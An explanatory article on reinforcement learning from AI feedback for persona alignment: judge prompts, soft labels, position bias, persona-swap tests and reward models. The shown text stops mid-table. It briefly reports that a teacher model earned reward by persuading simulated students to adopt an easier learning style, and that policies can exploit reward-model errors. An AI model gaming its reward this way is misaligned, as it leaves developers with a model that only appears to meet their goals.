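# Reinforcement learning from AI feedback for persona alignment: using a larger model's pairwise preferences as reward

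## What is trained, and whose persona it should fit

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model using a second model, usually a larger one, that judges its answers. In the basic form, the second model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Developers first used RLAIF to make chatbots less harmful. They now also use it for persona alignment, which means training a model to give answers that fit a description of the user it serves, a role it plays, or the character an assistant is supposed to have.

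### The policy, and how human feedback trains it

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It produces an answer by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the prompt as the situation and the complete answer as the action, so the policy is the language model in training, which gives each possible answer a probability. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights, which changes these probabilities.

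Developers start from a model that has only learned to continue text, most of it from the web. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base received the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

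Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first part of that further training. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers token by token. Liu and colleagues point out that good example answers are expensive to write, that a fixed collection does not reflect changes in taste, and that qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to copy. The last problem is the most serious for personas, since there are many ways to sound like a curious assistant. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

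Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on that ease of comparison. Lambert traces the standard recipe to OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022. It begins with SFT, so that the policy can already converse. People then compare pairs of answers, and each comparison produces a preference label that records which answer they preferred. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several models. Asked who the South African president was, one model replied "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

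Developers train a reward model on many such labels. This is usually a language model with a new final layer that returns a single number for a prompt and an answer, which is higher if people would probably prefer the answer. In the last stage, the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the SFT model. Without this limit, the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, since the reward model only approximates what people want.

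SFT corrects the model one token at a time, whereas RLHF scores the whole answer and also shows the model which kinds of answer to avoid. Lambert gives the example of two replies to someone panicking about a presentation. The blunt one tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while the warm one acknowledges the stress before giving much the same advice. Much of what people mean by a persona lies in differences like this, which a comparison can capture but a list of facts would miss.

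### A model takes over the comparisons

RLAIF makes one change to this recipe: a model, the judge, supplies the comparisons. Everything else can stay as it was.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the name "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" in *Constitutional AI*, a paper from Anthropic. They wanted an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why, because their earlier assistant had learned from human raters to give evasive replies. The policy wrote two responses to each prompt in a set designed to draw out harmful content, and a model chose between them according to one of only about ten written principles. No human labelled the responses for harmfulness, but the same reward model was also trained on human labels for helpfulness.

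Saving labour was one of several motives. Ten principles are easier to inspect than the tens of thousands of human labels RLHF typically needs, which nobody can read through and summarise. Developers can also rewrite a principle and relabel the data without hiring raters again. Bai and colleagues noted that RLHF had already moved partway towards AI feedback, since the reward during training comes from a model of human preferences rather than from a person judging each answer.

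The hybrid design left open whether AI labels could replace human ones altogether, as Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) observed in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Their team at Google trained reward models on AI labels alone and compared the resulting policies directly with RLHF policies on summarization and two kinds of dialogue. RLAIF did about as well or better. Their usual judge, PaLM 2 Large, was much bigger than the policy, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, and persona training has used the same arrangement. They trained the policy with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO, so the term "RLAIF" refers to the source of the preferences and not to a particular algorithm.

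Lambert now counts RLAIF among the default methods for training models after pretraining. His rule of thumb for the tradeoff is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Human raters disagree with each other, and much of their error averages out over a large dataset. A biased AI judge repeats the same error in label after label, and the policy can learn that error as easily as it would learn a correct preference.

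### Three things "persona" can mean

Researchers use "persona" for rather different targets. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides the literature into personalization, where the persona belongs to the user, and role-playing, where it belongs to the model. *AI YOU Town* (2026) still follows that division. An assistant's own lasting character fits neither category very well and is best treated separately.

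*SUMFORU* (Feng and Jiang, 2025) describes a system that summarizes product reviews to fit a particular shopper. One example in its instructions features a practical buyer who values durability and quality over price. The reviews describe a lotion bottle that leaked after a week, a product that broke down quickly and packaging that felt low-quality. The sample summary warns of poor durability and rates the product 3 out of 10 for this buyer. Someone who wanted a cheap stopgap might reasonably get a more favorable summary and rating. Knowing the user is difficult. For training, Feng and Jiang had a language model write each persona from a customer's past reviews, so the persona is an educated guess about a real person.

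Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, study roles that include a patient with a condition such as depression talking to a simulated therapist. Ordinary chat models play this patient badly, becoming "cured" and cheerful after one or a few turns of advice. Abdulhai and colleagues partly blame RLHF, which pushes models toward a helpful, sunny manner that a depressed person would not have. *PSI-Bench* (2026), a test of simulated depression patients, explains that this matters in practice because a simulator that departs from how patients really communicate can reinforce misconceptions and undermine the training it was built for.

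Simulated students have a similar weakness. In earlier work, a teacher model could persuade them to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach, and so earn reward for the wrong thing. But a role can also be too rigid, since real people change their minds. Abdulhai and colleagues concede that rewarding consistency may penalize reasonable changes.

An assistant's developer chooses the character the model should have, whoever is talking to it. Anthropic's *Claude’s Character* (2024) describes training the Claude 3 models toward traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and truthfulness, including a commitment not to say merely what people want to hear. Lambert calls the goal of such work a "stable, base persona". *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses an account in which a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and later training shifts the weight toward the helpful assistant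 without removing the others. A shopper's or patient's persona usually comes from the prompt, but the assistant's character has to hold when the prompt contains no persona.

A model's persona need not change the substance of its answers. Lambert reports an experiment with versions of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to be sarcastic, caring, casual or poetic. When asked where to buy steroids, every version declined in its own style.

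Suppose a model receives the message "A new kettle would cheer anyone up, don't you think? This one is only $15." If the model is serving the durability-minded shopper, and the reviews mention leaks, it should advise skipping this kettle because it will soon need replacing. If it is playing the depressed patient, a reply such as "Maybe. I don't really bother with tea any more" is much better, though useless as shopping advice. An assistant with a curious and candid character might say that a new kettle probably won't cheer anyone up for long and that it can't vouch for this one, then ask what has been getting the person down. A judge that doesn't know the persona has no good way to rank these replies.

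The aims can also conflict. Anthropic considered having Claude adopt the views of its user and rejected the idea as "pandering and insincere". But a review summarizer has to follow its shopper's priorities to be useful. Priorities about kettles are not moral or political views, but a persona description can easily contain both, and then somebody has to decide which parts the model should go along with.

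### Why AI labels appeal to developers here

The right answer depends on the persona, so a label made for one persona may be wrong for another, and the number of labels needed grows quickly. *PERSONA* (2024), a testbed for models that serve people with differing values, has 1,586 synthetic personas, 3,868 prompts and 317,200 feedback pairs. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference label costs roughly a dollar or more, and one from a frontier model less than a cent. At those prices, labeling that many pairs would cost roughly $317,000 or more with humans and less than $3,200 with AI.

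Accuracy matters as well as cost. A rater asked which summary suits a durability-minded shopper, or which line a grieving patient would say, has to judge from someone else's point of view. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) tested how well models do this when given only a persona. The models' choices showed low and inconsistent agreement with the preferences of the real people, which is a poor result if those choices are to serve as reward. However, human third parties did no better overall, and the models did better than they did on cases where the models expressed high certainty. Part of the case for an AI judge is therefore that hiring strangers would not fix the problem. Asking the actual users might, where they exist and are willing to answer.

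An assistant has only one character, so the argument from thousands of personas does not apply to it, but AI feedback lets developers revise that character faster. In Anthropic's procedure, Claude wrote messages relevant to a trait, produced several responses to each, and ranked them by how well they fitted the trait. Anthropic then trained a preference model on the rankings. To change the character, developers edit the list of traits and run the procedure again. Anthropic used no human feedback as training data, but its researchers still checked closely how each trait changed the model's behaviour.

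### One prompt through the loop

Feng and Jiang's policy is a small model, Qwen3-4B. Before any reinforcement learning, they used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train it to imitate summaries and suitability scores produced by Qwen3-235B, a model nearly sixty times its size.

The policy receives the shopper's persona and the reviews of the leaking lotion, then writes several summaries, with randomness increased so that they differ. Suppose one starts with the leak and the early breakdown and gives the product 3 out of 10, while another starts with "works okay at first", mentions the leak briefly and gives it 6. Both are fluent, and neither invents anything. Qwen3-235B, this time as judge, compares the two given the persona and should prefer the summary that puts durability first. It also compares other pairs from the same batch.

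The comparisons are then converted into scores. In the classic method, a reward model learns from the labels and assigns the scores. Feng and Jiang describe a shorter method, in which the judge assigns the scores itself based on its comparisons. Abdulhai and colleagues drop the pairs entirely, and their judge checks each line of dialogue on its own for consistency. Either way, PPO uses the scores to slightly adjust the policy's weights, so that summaries like the better one become a little more likely and summaries like the worse one a little less.

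Each update changes the policy very little. Training continues with another shopper and another product, and because the same weights produce every summary, what the policy learned from the lotion carries over. Feng and Jiang made one pass over 3,000 training pairs of persona and product in this stage. After training, a shopper types in what she cares about, and the small model answers without the judge.

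## How a larger model compares two answers

### One label, step by step

To get a preference label, a developer inserts two of the policy's answers into a template and sends it to the judge. Lee and colleagues' template contains a preamble describing the task, optionally a few solved examples, the text with its two candidate answers, and a short ending such as "Preferred Response=", after which the judge supplies the next token.

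Persona training adds the persona. *EpiPersona* is a 2026 study of how to model the preferences of different users, and the judge prompt in *EpiPersona* (2026) contains a conversation, two completions and a user's preference profile, then asks which completion that user would more likely prefer. For the shopper in Feng and Jiang's lotion example, a prompt in this style might read:

> You compare summaries of product reviews. Choose the summary that serves this particular shopper better.
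>
> Shopper: a practical buyer who values durability and quality over price.
>
> Reviews: [the reviews of the leaking lotion]
>
> Summary 1: The bottle leaked within a week and the packaging feels cheap. Poor durability. Suitability: 3 out of 10.
>
> Summary 2: Works okay at first and costs little, though one buyer mentions a leak. Suitability: 6 out of 10.
>
> Better summary (1 or 2):

Most of the judge's probability for the next token should fall on "1" and "2", but some goes to other tokens, such as a line break. Suppose "1" gets 0.45 and "2" gets 0.15. The developer ignores the other tokens and rescales these two so that they add up to one. The soft label is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75 for summary 1 and 0.25 for summary 2.

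In practice the software returns the logarithms of the two probabilities, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, and the rescaling is a softmax:

p = e^ℓ₁ / (e^ℓ₁ + e^ℓ₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂))

The preference depends only on the difference ℓ₁ − ℓ₂, which equals the log-odds of the preference. This difference is 0 for an even split, 1.1 for a label of 0.75 and 2.2 for a label of 0.90.

A developer can also ignore the probabilities and read the verdict from the judge's written reply. A baseline prompt in *P-GenRM* (2026), a paper on personalized reward models, has the judge write a rationale and then the integer 1 or 2. This produces a hard label, which is the same whether the judge favored an answer with 51% probability or 99%.

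Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones. They suspected this was because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated. When a calibrated judge gives an answer a probability of 0.70, that answer is better about 70% of the time, so the label also shows how close the call was.

Bai and colleagues put a written principle in the prompt where a persona prompt would describe the persona. For each label, they drew the principle at random from a list of 16. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...", and many of the others mean much the same. Even so, the mixture led to a noticeably more robust reward model than a single principle did. This is probably because a quirk of wording that affects one label in sixteen is harder for the policy to exploit than one that affects them all. Developers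 could paraphrase a persona description in the same way, although Bai and colleagues tested only principles about harmlessness.

### The persona-swap test

A judge can produce sensible labels while ignoring the persona. Summary 1 above is more specific than summary 2, so a judge might choose it even without using the line about the shopper.

The persona-swap test checks whether the judge takes the persona into account. The developer keeps the reviews and both summaries, replaces the shopper with one who should have the opposite preference (say, a traveller who wants the cheapest lotion that will last a weekend), and asks the judge again. If the verdict never changes over many such swaps, the judge is rating general quality. Training on its labels may still improve the summaries, but it won't tailor them to different shoppers.

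Soft labels make the test more sensitive. Suppose summary 1 gets a label of 0.75 for the durability-minded buyer and 0.70 for the traveller. The log-odds fall only from 1.10 to 0.85, so nearly all of the preference is independent of the persona. If the traveller's label were 0.30, the log-odds would fall from 1.10 to −0.85, and the persona would account for nearly all of the preference.

The test needs pairs on which the two personas disagree. If one summary includes a complaint that no reviewer made, every shopper should reject it, so the same verdict for both personas is correct.

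Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, ran a version of this test on single answers. They took dialogue replies written to express a high or low level of one of the "Big Five" personality traits, and paired each reply with both its original profile and the opposite one, such as high and low openness. The judge rated how well the reply fitted each profile from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4 gave the right profile a higher score in 97.0% of cases. It scored 98.5% on a second measure that gives half credit for ties, so it must have tied on the other 3% and never scored the wrong profile higher. The much weaker Llama 3.1 scored 55.2% on the first measure. A strong recent judge does take the persona into account, at least when the alternative is its exact opposite.

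### Reasoning before the verdict

Judges often do better if they write out their reasons first. Lee and colleagues did this in two calls. In the first, they asked the judge to consider qualities such as coherence and accuracy and to explain which summary was better. In the second, they added that explanation to the original prompt and read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" as before. A persona version of the prompt could ask what this shopper cares about and which summary addresses it.

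The larger model's explanation usually states which answer is better, so the next token is almost certain. Bai and colleagues found that the probabilities after such reasoning were typically close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated, which makes these soft labels almost as coarse as hard ones.

They fixed this by clamping the probabilities. Limits of 20% and 80%, which turn a label of 98% into 80%, helped slightly. Limits of 40% and 60% helped more, so they used those for their main results. Without clamping, the trained policy gave more extreme responses.

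Clamping doesn't restore the lost information. If the judge gives 0.99 both to an obvious winner and to the winner of a close call, both labels become 0.60. But clamping does make each label much less confident, lowering its log-odds from 4.6 to 0.4, so training on these labels pushes a reward model less strongly to score the two answers far apart.

Another option is to sample several explanations and average the resulting probabilities, so that a close call gives a probability nearer 50%. Bai and colleagues averaged over five explanations and saw a small gain in the judge's accuracy on 438 test comparisons. But Lee and colleagues found that averaging consistently lowered agreement with human labels, possibly because explanations sampled with added randomness are worse than the single most likely one.

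### Agreement with human labels

To measure agreement, Lee and colleagues reduced each soft label to its winner and counted how often human raters had preferred the same answer. A judge that guessed would score 50%. They compared three sizes of the PaLM 2 model on summaries of Reddit posts, and also checked how often each one chose the same position after they swapped the two summaries:

| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Same position preferred in both orders | Position favoured in those cases |
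|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 56% | Second (99%) |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% | Second (91%) |
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% | First (94%) |

Extra-Small is the same size as the policy Lee and colleagues trained, so the table gives reasonable support for using a larger model as judge. An earlier estimate of agreement between human raters on this dataset was 73–77%. Comparing the large judge with that figure makes it look somewhat better than it is, because Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which the human rater was confident.

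Prompt style mattered much less than model size. With PaLM 2 Large, a basic prompt reached 76.1% agreement on summaries, and adding reasoning raised this to 77.5%. Detailed rating instructions gave 77.4% without reasoning and 78.0% with it. On helpful dialogue, reasoning raised the basic prompt's agreement from 67.8% to 69.1%, and the detailed instructions added almost nothing. Solved examples helped only with harmlessness. On summaries, adding eight examples to the detailed prompt lowered agreement to 69.8%, a larger change than any gain from better wording. Developers who add examples to a persona prompt should check that the examples help.

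Newer judges have not left these figures far behind on open-ended questions. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human preference labels. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the human label 58.0% of the time with a minimal prompt. With a scoring rubric, step-by-step reasoning and both orders, it reached 69.5%. The best result of all was 71.0%, from the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same treatment. (Ties were a third possible verdict here, so these percentages are harder to earn than those in the table.)

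*Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 judges, and its results suggest why progress looks slow. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. All 21 judges scored between 0.376 and 0.511 on MT-Bench, but they ranged from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers. Better models score clearly higher when there is a right answer, but disagreement between people limits how well any judge can score on matters of taste, which include much of persona fit.

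### Position bias and asking twice

The last two columns of the table show position bias, a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. The direction of the bias varies even within one family of models, as the two smaller judges tended to prefer the second summary and the large one the first. A developer can't correct for the bias by always putting the weaker candidate in the favoured position, even if they knew in advance which one was weaker.

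Some changes of verdict could be ordinary inconsistency. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple way to tell. If a judge picks its favourite of two answers with probability p each time, whatever the order, two separate verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. A higher rate means that order itself is affecting the verdict. In the paper's tests of four families of older open-weight models, the verdict reversed on 55.4% of pairs, with Gemma 2 the worst at 78.8%. PaLM 2 Extra-Small's rate of 56% is also above 50%.

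The usual remedy for position bias is to query the judge with the answers in both orders and average the two soft labels, as Lee and colleagues did. For example, suppose the judge would prefer answer A with probability 0.60 if position had no effect, and being shown first adds 2 to an answer's log-odds.

- The true log-odds for A are ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41.
- With A first, they become 0.41 + 2 = 2.41, a probability of 0.92.
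- With A second, they become 0.41 − 2 = −1.59, a probability of 0.17.
- The average is (0.92 + 0.17) / 2 = 0.54.

Averaging keeps the direction of the preference but weakens it. The log-odds of 0.54 are about 0.17, less than half the true value. Averaging weakens clear preferences less. A true 0.90 becomes 0.985 in one order and 0.55 in the other, which average to 0.77, and the model prefers the same answer both times.

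Hard labels lose more information. In the first example, the judge picks whichever answer comes first, so the developer can only record a tie, which hides the judge's real lean towards A. Asking once in a random order gives the same 0.54 on average over many similar pairs with half as many queries, but each label is badly wrong in one direction or the other.

Averaging the log-odds instead gives (2.41 − 1.59) / 2 = 0.41 in the example, which converts back to exactly the original 0.60. This works because the example treats position as a fixed shift. *DIAL* (2026) explains that statisticians have long been able to build order effects into the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of paired comparisons. But it also cites evidence that sensitivity to order varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison, so the shift may not be fixed for a real judge.

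#### Position bias in newer judges

Position bias looks nearly solved in two of the 2026 audits. Soumik found a bias of at most 0.04 in all five judges, on a scale where 1 would mean always choosing the first answer. In *Reliability without Validity*, the first answer's share of wins differed from one half by only 0.002 when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, but by 0.192 when the judge was the small Qwen 3 8B.

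Both measures can miss much of the effect of answer order. Soumik gave the judges pairs of identical answers and allowed them to call a tie, which let them avoid choosing a position. Training prompts usually don't offer that option. A judge that favors the first position on some pairs and the second on others can also show almost no overall tilt, even if it often reverses its choice when the answers are swapped.

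In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarize 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, kept the summaries nearly equal in length, and required four LLM judges to pick one from each pair. Swapping the order of the two summaries changed the winner in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and up to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

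The favoured position depended on the layout of the prompt. With the article above the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs, and whichever came second in both orders for 1%. With the article below them, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge tended to favour the summary next to the article. Moving the reviews to the end of the lotion prompt might change which summary benefits.

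The summaries were almost paraphrases of one another, and Zarei and colleagues think the judges relied on position because they had little else to distinguish them by. This fits a result in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), where the clearly stronger of two models won overall in every repeat of the test, whichever position its answers had. Persona training is closer to the case of the similar summaries, because both answers come from the same policy and respond to the same prompt, so many pairs will be close.

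Position bias also varies between recent models of a similar class. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports almost no overall position effect for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a set of news summaries, but a strong preference for the second answer in Claude Haiku 4.5. Developers therefore need to measure position bias with their own judge model and prompt.

#### What a flipped verdict is worth

Pairs that flip contain little usable information. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compares the verdicts of four judges with JudgeBench's reference answers. When a verdict stayed the same after the swap, the judges were right 60–69% of the time. When it flipped, their first verdict was right 47–51% of the time, which is about chance. Pulling the labels of flipped pairs towards 0.5 therefore discards little information.

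If the same holds for Lee and colleagues' judges, position bias explains most of the difference between small and large ones. Suppose each judge is right half the time on the pairs it flips. To reach its overall score, PaLM 2 Extra-Small would have to agree with people on about 79% of the remaining pairs, against 84% for PaLM 2 Large. By this rough calculation, the gap on those pairs is 5 points, compared with 15 points between the overall scores in the table.

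Soumik found that recording a tie whenever the judge's preference changed after the answers were swapped could substantially lower measured accuracy. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is plainly better but the other has superficial appeal, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3%. Some of this drop may come from the scoring, because a tie always counts as wrong when there is a correct answer, while a random guess would be right half the time. If GPT-4o changed its preference on about 22% of the pairs and was guessing on those, scoring them as ties would by itself lower its accuracy by 11 points. On ordinary MT-Bench pairs, which human raters also sometimes judge to be ties, the same rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 63.5% to 68.2%.

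Letting the judge answer "equal" without any other change made order disagreement worse in six of Zarei and colleagues' eight settings. Disagreement fell by 44–65% when the judge also wrote an analysis of each summary and compared them one criterion at a time. However, the judge then called 51–67% of comparisons equal in both orders and named a consistent winner in only 9–29%. Those ties may accurately reflect near-identical summaries, but the developer still pays for many comparisons that give the policy no preference to learn from.

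### How well models judge persona fit

Most of these figures concern general quality. A judge could agree with people about which summary is clearer but still be bad at deciding which one suits a particular shopper, or whether a line sounds like a particular patient.

Abdulhai and colleagues tested the judge used in their persona training, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, against 30 human annotators. The annotators rated lines of dialogue for consistency from 1 to 6, and ratings of 4 or more counted as consistent. The judge labeled lines as either consistent or inconsistent. On average, it agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other.

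It is unclear how much more the judge agrees with humans than the humans agree with each other, because the paper gives two sets of numbers. In the text, Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several raters) is 0.400 between the judge and humans and 0.063 among the humans, with raw agreement of 76.7% and 69.2%. In the tables, kappa is 0.552 and 0.303, with raw agreement of 80.0% and 72.9%. One row of the tables lists a kappa of 0.504 beside raw agreement of 49.6%, which is impossible if both come from the same ratings, since kappa can't exceed raw agreement.

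The direction of the result is the same in both versions, but the discrepancy affects its meaning. If kappa was 0.063, the annotators barely agreed beyond chance, so beating them is weak evidence that the judge is good. A kappa of 0.303 would mean they shared at least a modest standard for the judge to match. The judge did better on simulated students than on patients, whose consistency depends more on emotional tone and implied meaning.

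A smaller check of a newer judge is more encouraging. *From Facts to Insights* (2026), a paper on role-playing agents with long-term memory, compares GPT-5.1's scores on 200 queries with those of two human annotators. GPT-5.1's scores correlated with the annotators' scores at 0.82 and 0.84, and the two annotators' scores correlated with each other at 0.88.

#### Answers that are nearly in character

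Agreement of this kind can hide weakness on close cases, because most answers in a test set may be plainly in or out of character, whereas a partly trained policy will produce many that are nearly right. Li and colleagues built a second, harder test from near misses. In one case, the persona is a highly agreeable person whose friend congratulates them on finishing a book. The reply written for this persona thanks the friend for their kindness and selflessness. A near miss thanks the friend and proposes dinner and drinks, which is also a natural reply but was written for a highly extraverted person.

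The judge had to score the right match above two near misses. GPT-5.4 did this in 44.6% of cases, or 46.6% when asked to consider specific aspects of behaviour first. Three human annotators reached 75% on a sample of 50 cases. Li and colleagues found that judges gave high scores to many fluent replies that didn't fit the persona. The persona-swap test is meant to expose this error, but swapping in only exact opposites makes it too easy, so a developer should also swap in similar personas.

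The gap between GPT-5.4 and the humans looks smaller on a fairer measure for RLAIF, which compares each right answer with one near miss at a time and gives ties half credit. On this measure, GPT-5.4 scores about 79% and the humans 90.5%. The strict test counts every tie as a failure, and scoring answers from 1 to 5 produces many ties. Forcing the judge to choose would eliminate ties, but on close pairs it might choose based on the order of the answers. The humans' errors also suggest that some cases are ambiguous, since a warm, grateful reply could easily come from an extravert.

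Asking the judge specific questions seems to help. Li and colleagues replaced the single score with three separate judgements: the reply's aim, its attitude towards the other person, and its wording style. For each one, they read the judge's probabilities for "fits", "unclear" and "doesn't fit", normalized them much like the soft label above, and averaged the three probabilities of "fits". With the older open model Qwen2.5 as judge, the strict score rose from 36.5% to 68.2%. Much of that increase probably comes from replacing whole-number scores with probabilities, which almost never tie. On the measure with half credit for ties, the score rose from 71.7% to 80.9%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with ordinary prompting.

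Explicit criteria also produced close agreement in *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone-operating agents that must respect a user's preferences. On 100 recorded attempts, the judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of individual criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. Whether an agent satisfied a stated preference is much easier to judge than whether a reply sounds agreeable, so the figure doesn't apply to character and tone. Still, the result suggests writing "mentions durability problems before price" in a shopper's prompt, where possible, instead of leaving the judge to infer what a practical buyer would want.

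Role-play has fewer criteria that can be written down like this. *PersonaEval* (2025) tests a more basic skill, which is identifying the character who is speaking in dialogue from novels, scripts and transcripts. The models it tested did worse than people. General reasoning ability helped but training on role-play did not, so a developer choosing a judge for a simulated patient might do better with a strong reasoning model than with one trained on role-play.

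A description of a real user may also be wrong or incomplete. A judge can apply "values durability over price" perfectly and still choose the summary that this shopper would have liked less. This is one possible explanation for the low agreement with real people's preferences that Dong and colleagues found. Their judges did better when they expressed high certainty, so a developer can drop the uncertain labels or move them towards 0.5. For a fictional patient or an assistant's own character, the developer's description is the standard, and the judge only has to apply it correctly.

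## From comparisons to a reward

PPO needs a reward for each answer, but a preference label compares two answers. A soft label of 0.75 for the blunt summary of the leaking lotion means only that the judge leans towards it over one other summary. Against a better summary, it might get 0.30. Developers can get a reward for each answer by training a reward model on many labels, or by comparing several answers to the same prompt and rewarding each one according to how often it wins. They can also ask the judge to score each answer by itself.

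### Training a reward model

A reward model gives one answer a score, although no label in its training data contains a score. The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 supplies the link. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength w, greater than zero, and that the probability of answer 1 beating answer 2 is its share of their combined strength:

P(1 beats 2) = w₁ / (w₁ + w₂)

With strengths of 3 and 2, answer 1 wins 60% of the time. A neural network can more easily produce a number that may be negative, so developers write each strength as e^r, where r is the reward:

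P(1 beats 2) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

This is the same function that turned the judge's two log-probabilities into a soft label, so the gap between two rewards equals the log-odds of the preference. As Lambert points out, the probability depends only on this gap. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves it unchanged.

Training looks for rewards whose gaps reproduce the labels. If q is the soft label for answer 1, the cross-entropy loss on that pair is:

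loss = −q ln σ(r₁ − r₂) − (1 − q) ln σ(r₂ − r₁)

Lee and colleagues used this loss for their AI labels. With human labels, q is normally 1 for the preferred answer and the second term disappears. For a label of 0.6, the loss behaves as follows:

| Reward gap r₁ − r₂ | Predicted preference for answer 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.405 | 0.60 | 0.673 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.927 |

The loss is lowest where the prediction equals the label, at a gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.405. Rewards of 0.405 and 0 fit this label perfectly, and so do 10.405 and 10. A gap of 2 is in the right direction but gives a higher loss than a gap of 0, because it implies much more confidence than the judge's label of 0.6.

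A hard label has no such stopping point. The loss is 0.127 at a reward gap of 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.002 at 6, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. In practice, the gap is limited because the same weights have to score every answer, some labels contradict others, and developers most often make only one pass over the data, which Lambert recommends to guard against overfitting.

The formula also shows what Bai and colleagues achieved by clamping their overconfident labels:

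| Label | Largest reward gap it implies |
|---|---|
| Clamped to 40–60% | ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405 |
| Clamped to 20–80% | ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.386 |
| Unclamped, 98% | ln(0.98 / 0.02) = 3.89 |
| Hard | no finite limit |

PPO weighs the reward against the KL penalty, so a smaller gap gives the policy less reason to move away from its starting point.

These limits apply to single labels, not to the reward model as a whole. Suppose the judge strongly prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, and clamping sets all three labels to 0.60. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. The gap between A and C is then 0.54, more than any single label implies.

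#### What the reward model learns about a persona

For persona training, the developer has to include the persona in the reward model's input, along with the reviews and the summary. Otherwise the reward model can only learn which summaries shoppers prefer on average.

The reward model might not use the persona even when it is in the input. Liu and colleagues show that if the score is a weighted sum of features that a language model extracts from the text, fitting the labels is a logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. Any feature that depends only on the shopper is the same for both summaries and cancels out. The model can therefore learn about the persona only from features that depend on both the shopper and the summary, and the labels provide little evidence about those unless they include similar pairs judged for different shoppers. The persona-swap test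 also works on a reward model, using the difference in reward between the two summaries instead of the judge's log-odds.

Sampling more summaries per shopper produces many more labels, since four summaries form six pairs and nine form 36. But these labels overlap heavily. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT team had people rank four to nine answers per prompt and found that the reward model overfit when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. They instead kept the pairs from each prompt in one batch and averaged their losses.

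The reward model is often much smaller than the judge. Lee and colleagues built theirs from PaLM 2 Extra-Small and described this as distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. A reward model's agreement with human preferences does not always predict how good the resulting policy will be. Their reward model for summaries agreed with held-out human preferences 77.9% of the time when the judge had used a basic prompt and 74.2% when it had used detailed instructions and reasoning, but the second reward model produced the better policy.

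The method does not depend on who supplies the labels. *PERSA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) used a Bradley–Terry reward model and PPO to teach a model one professor's way of commenting on student code. The preferred comments came from the professor or matched the professor's preferences, so the score combined correctness with tone. A correct but curt comment might score about the same as a warm but mistaken one, and the score given to PPO would not distinguish one fault from the other.

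### Comparing answers within a group

The second method needs no reward model. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, the judge compares every pair in both orders, and the reward for each answer is its average probability of winning. Suppose the policy writes four summaries of the lotion reviews. After averaging over the two orders, the judge's preferences are:

| | against A | against B | against C | against D | Reward |
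|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.2 | – | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | – | 0.6 | 0.43 |
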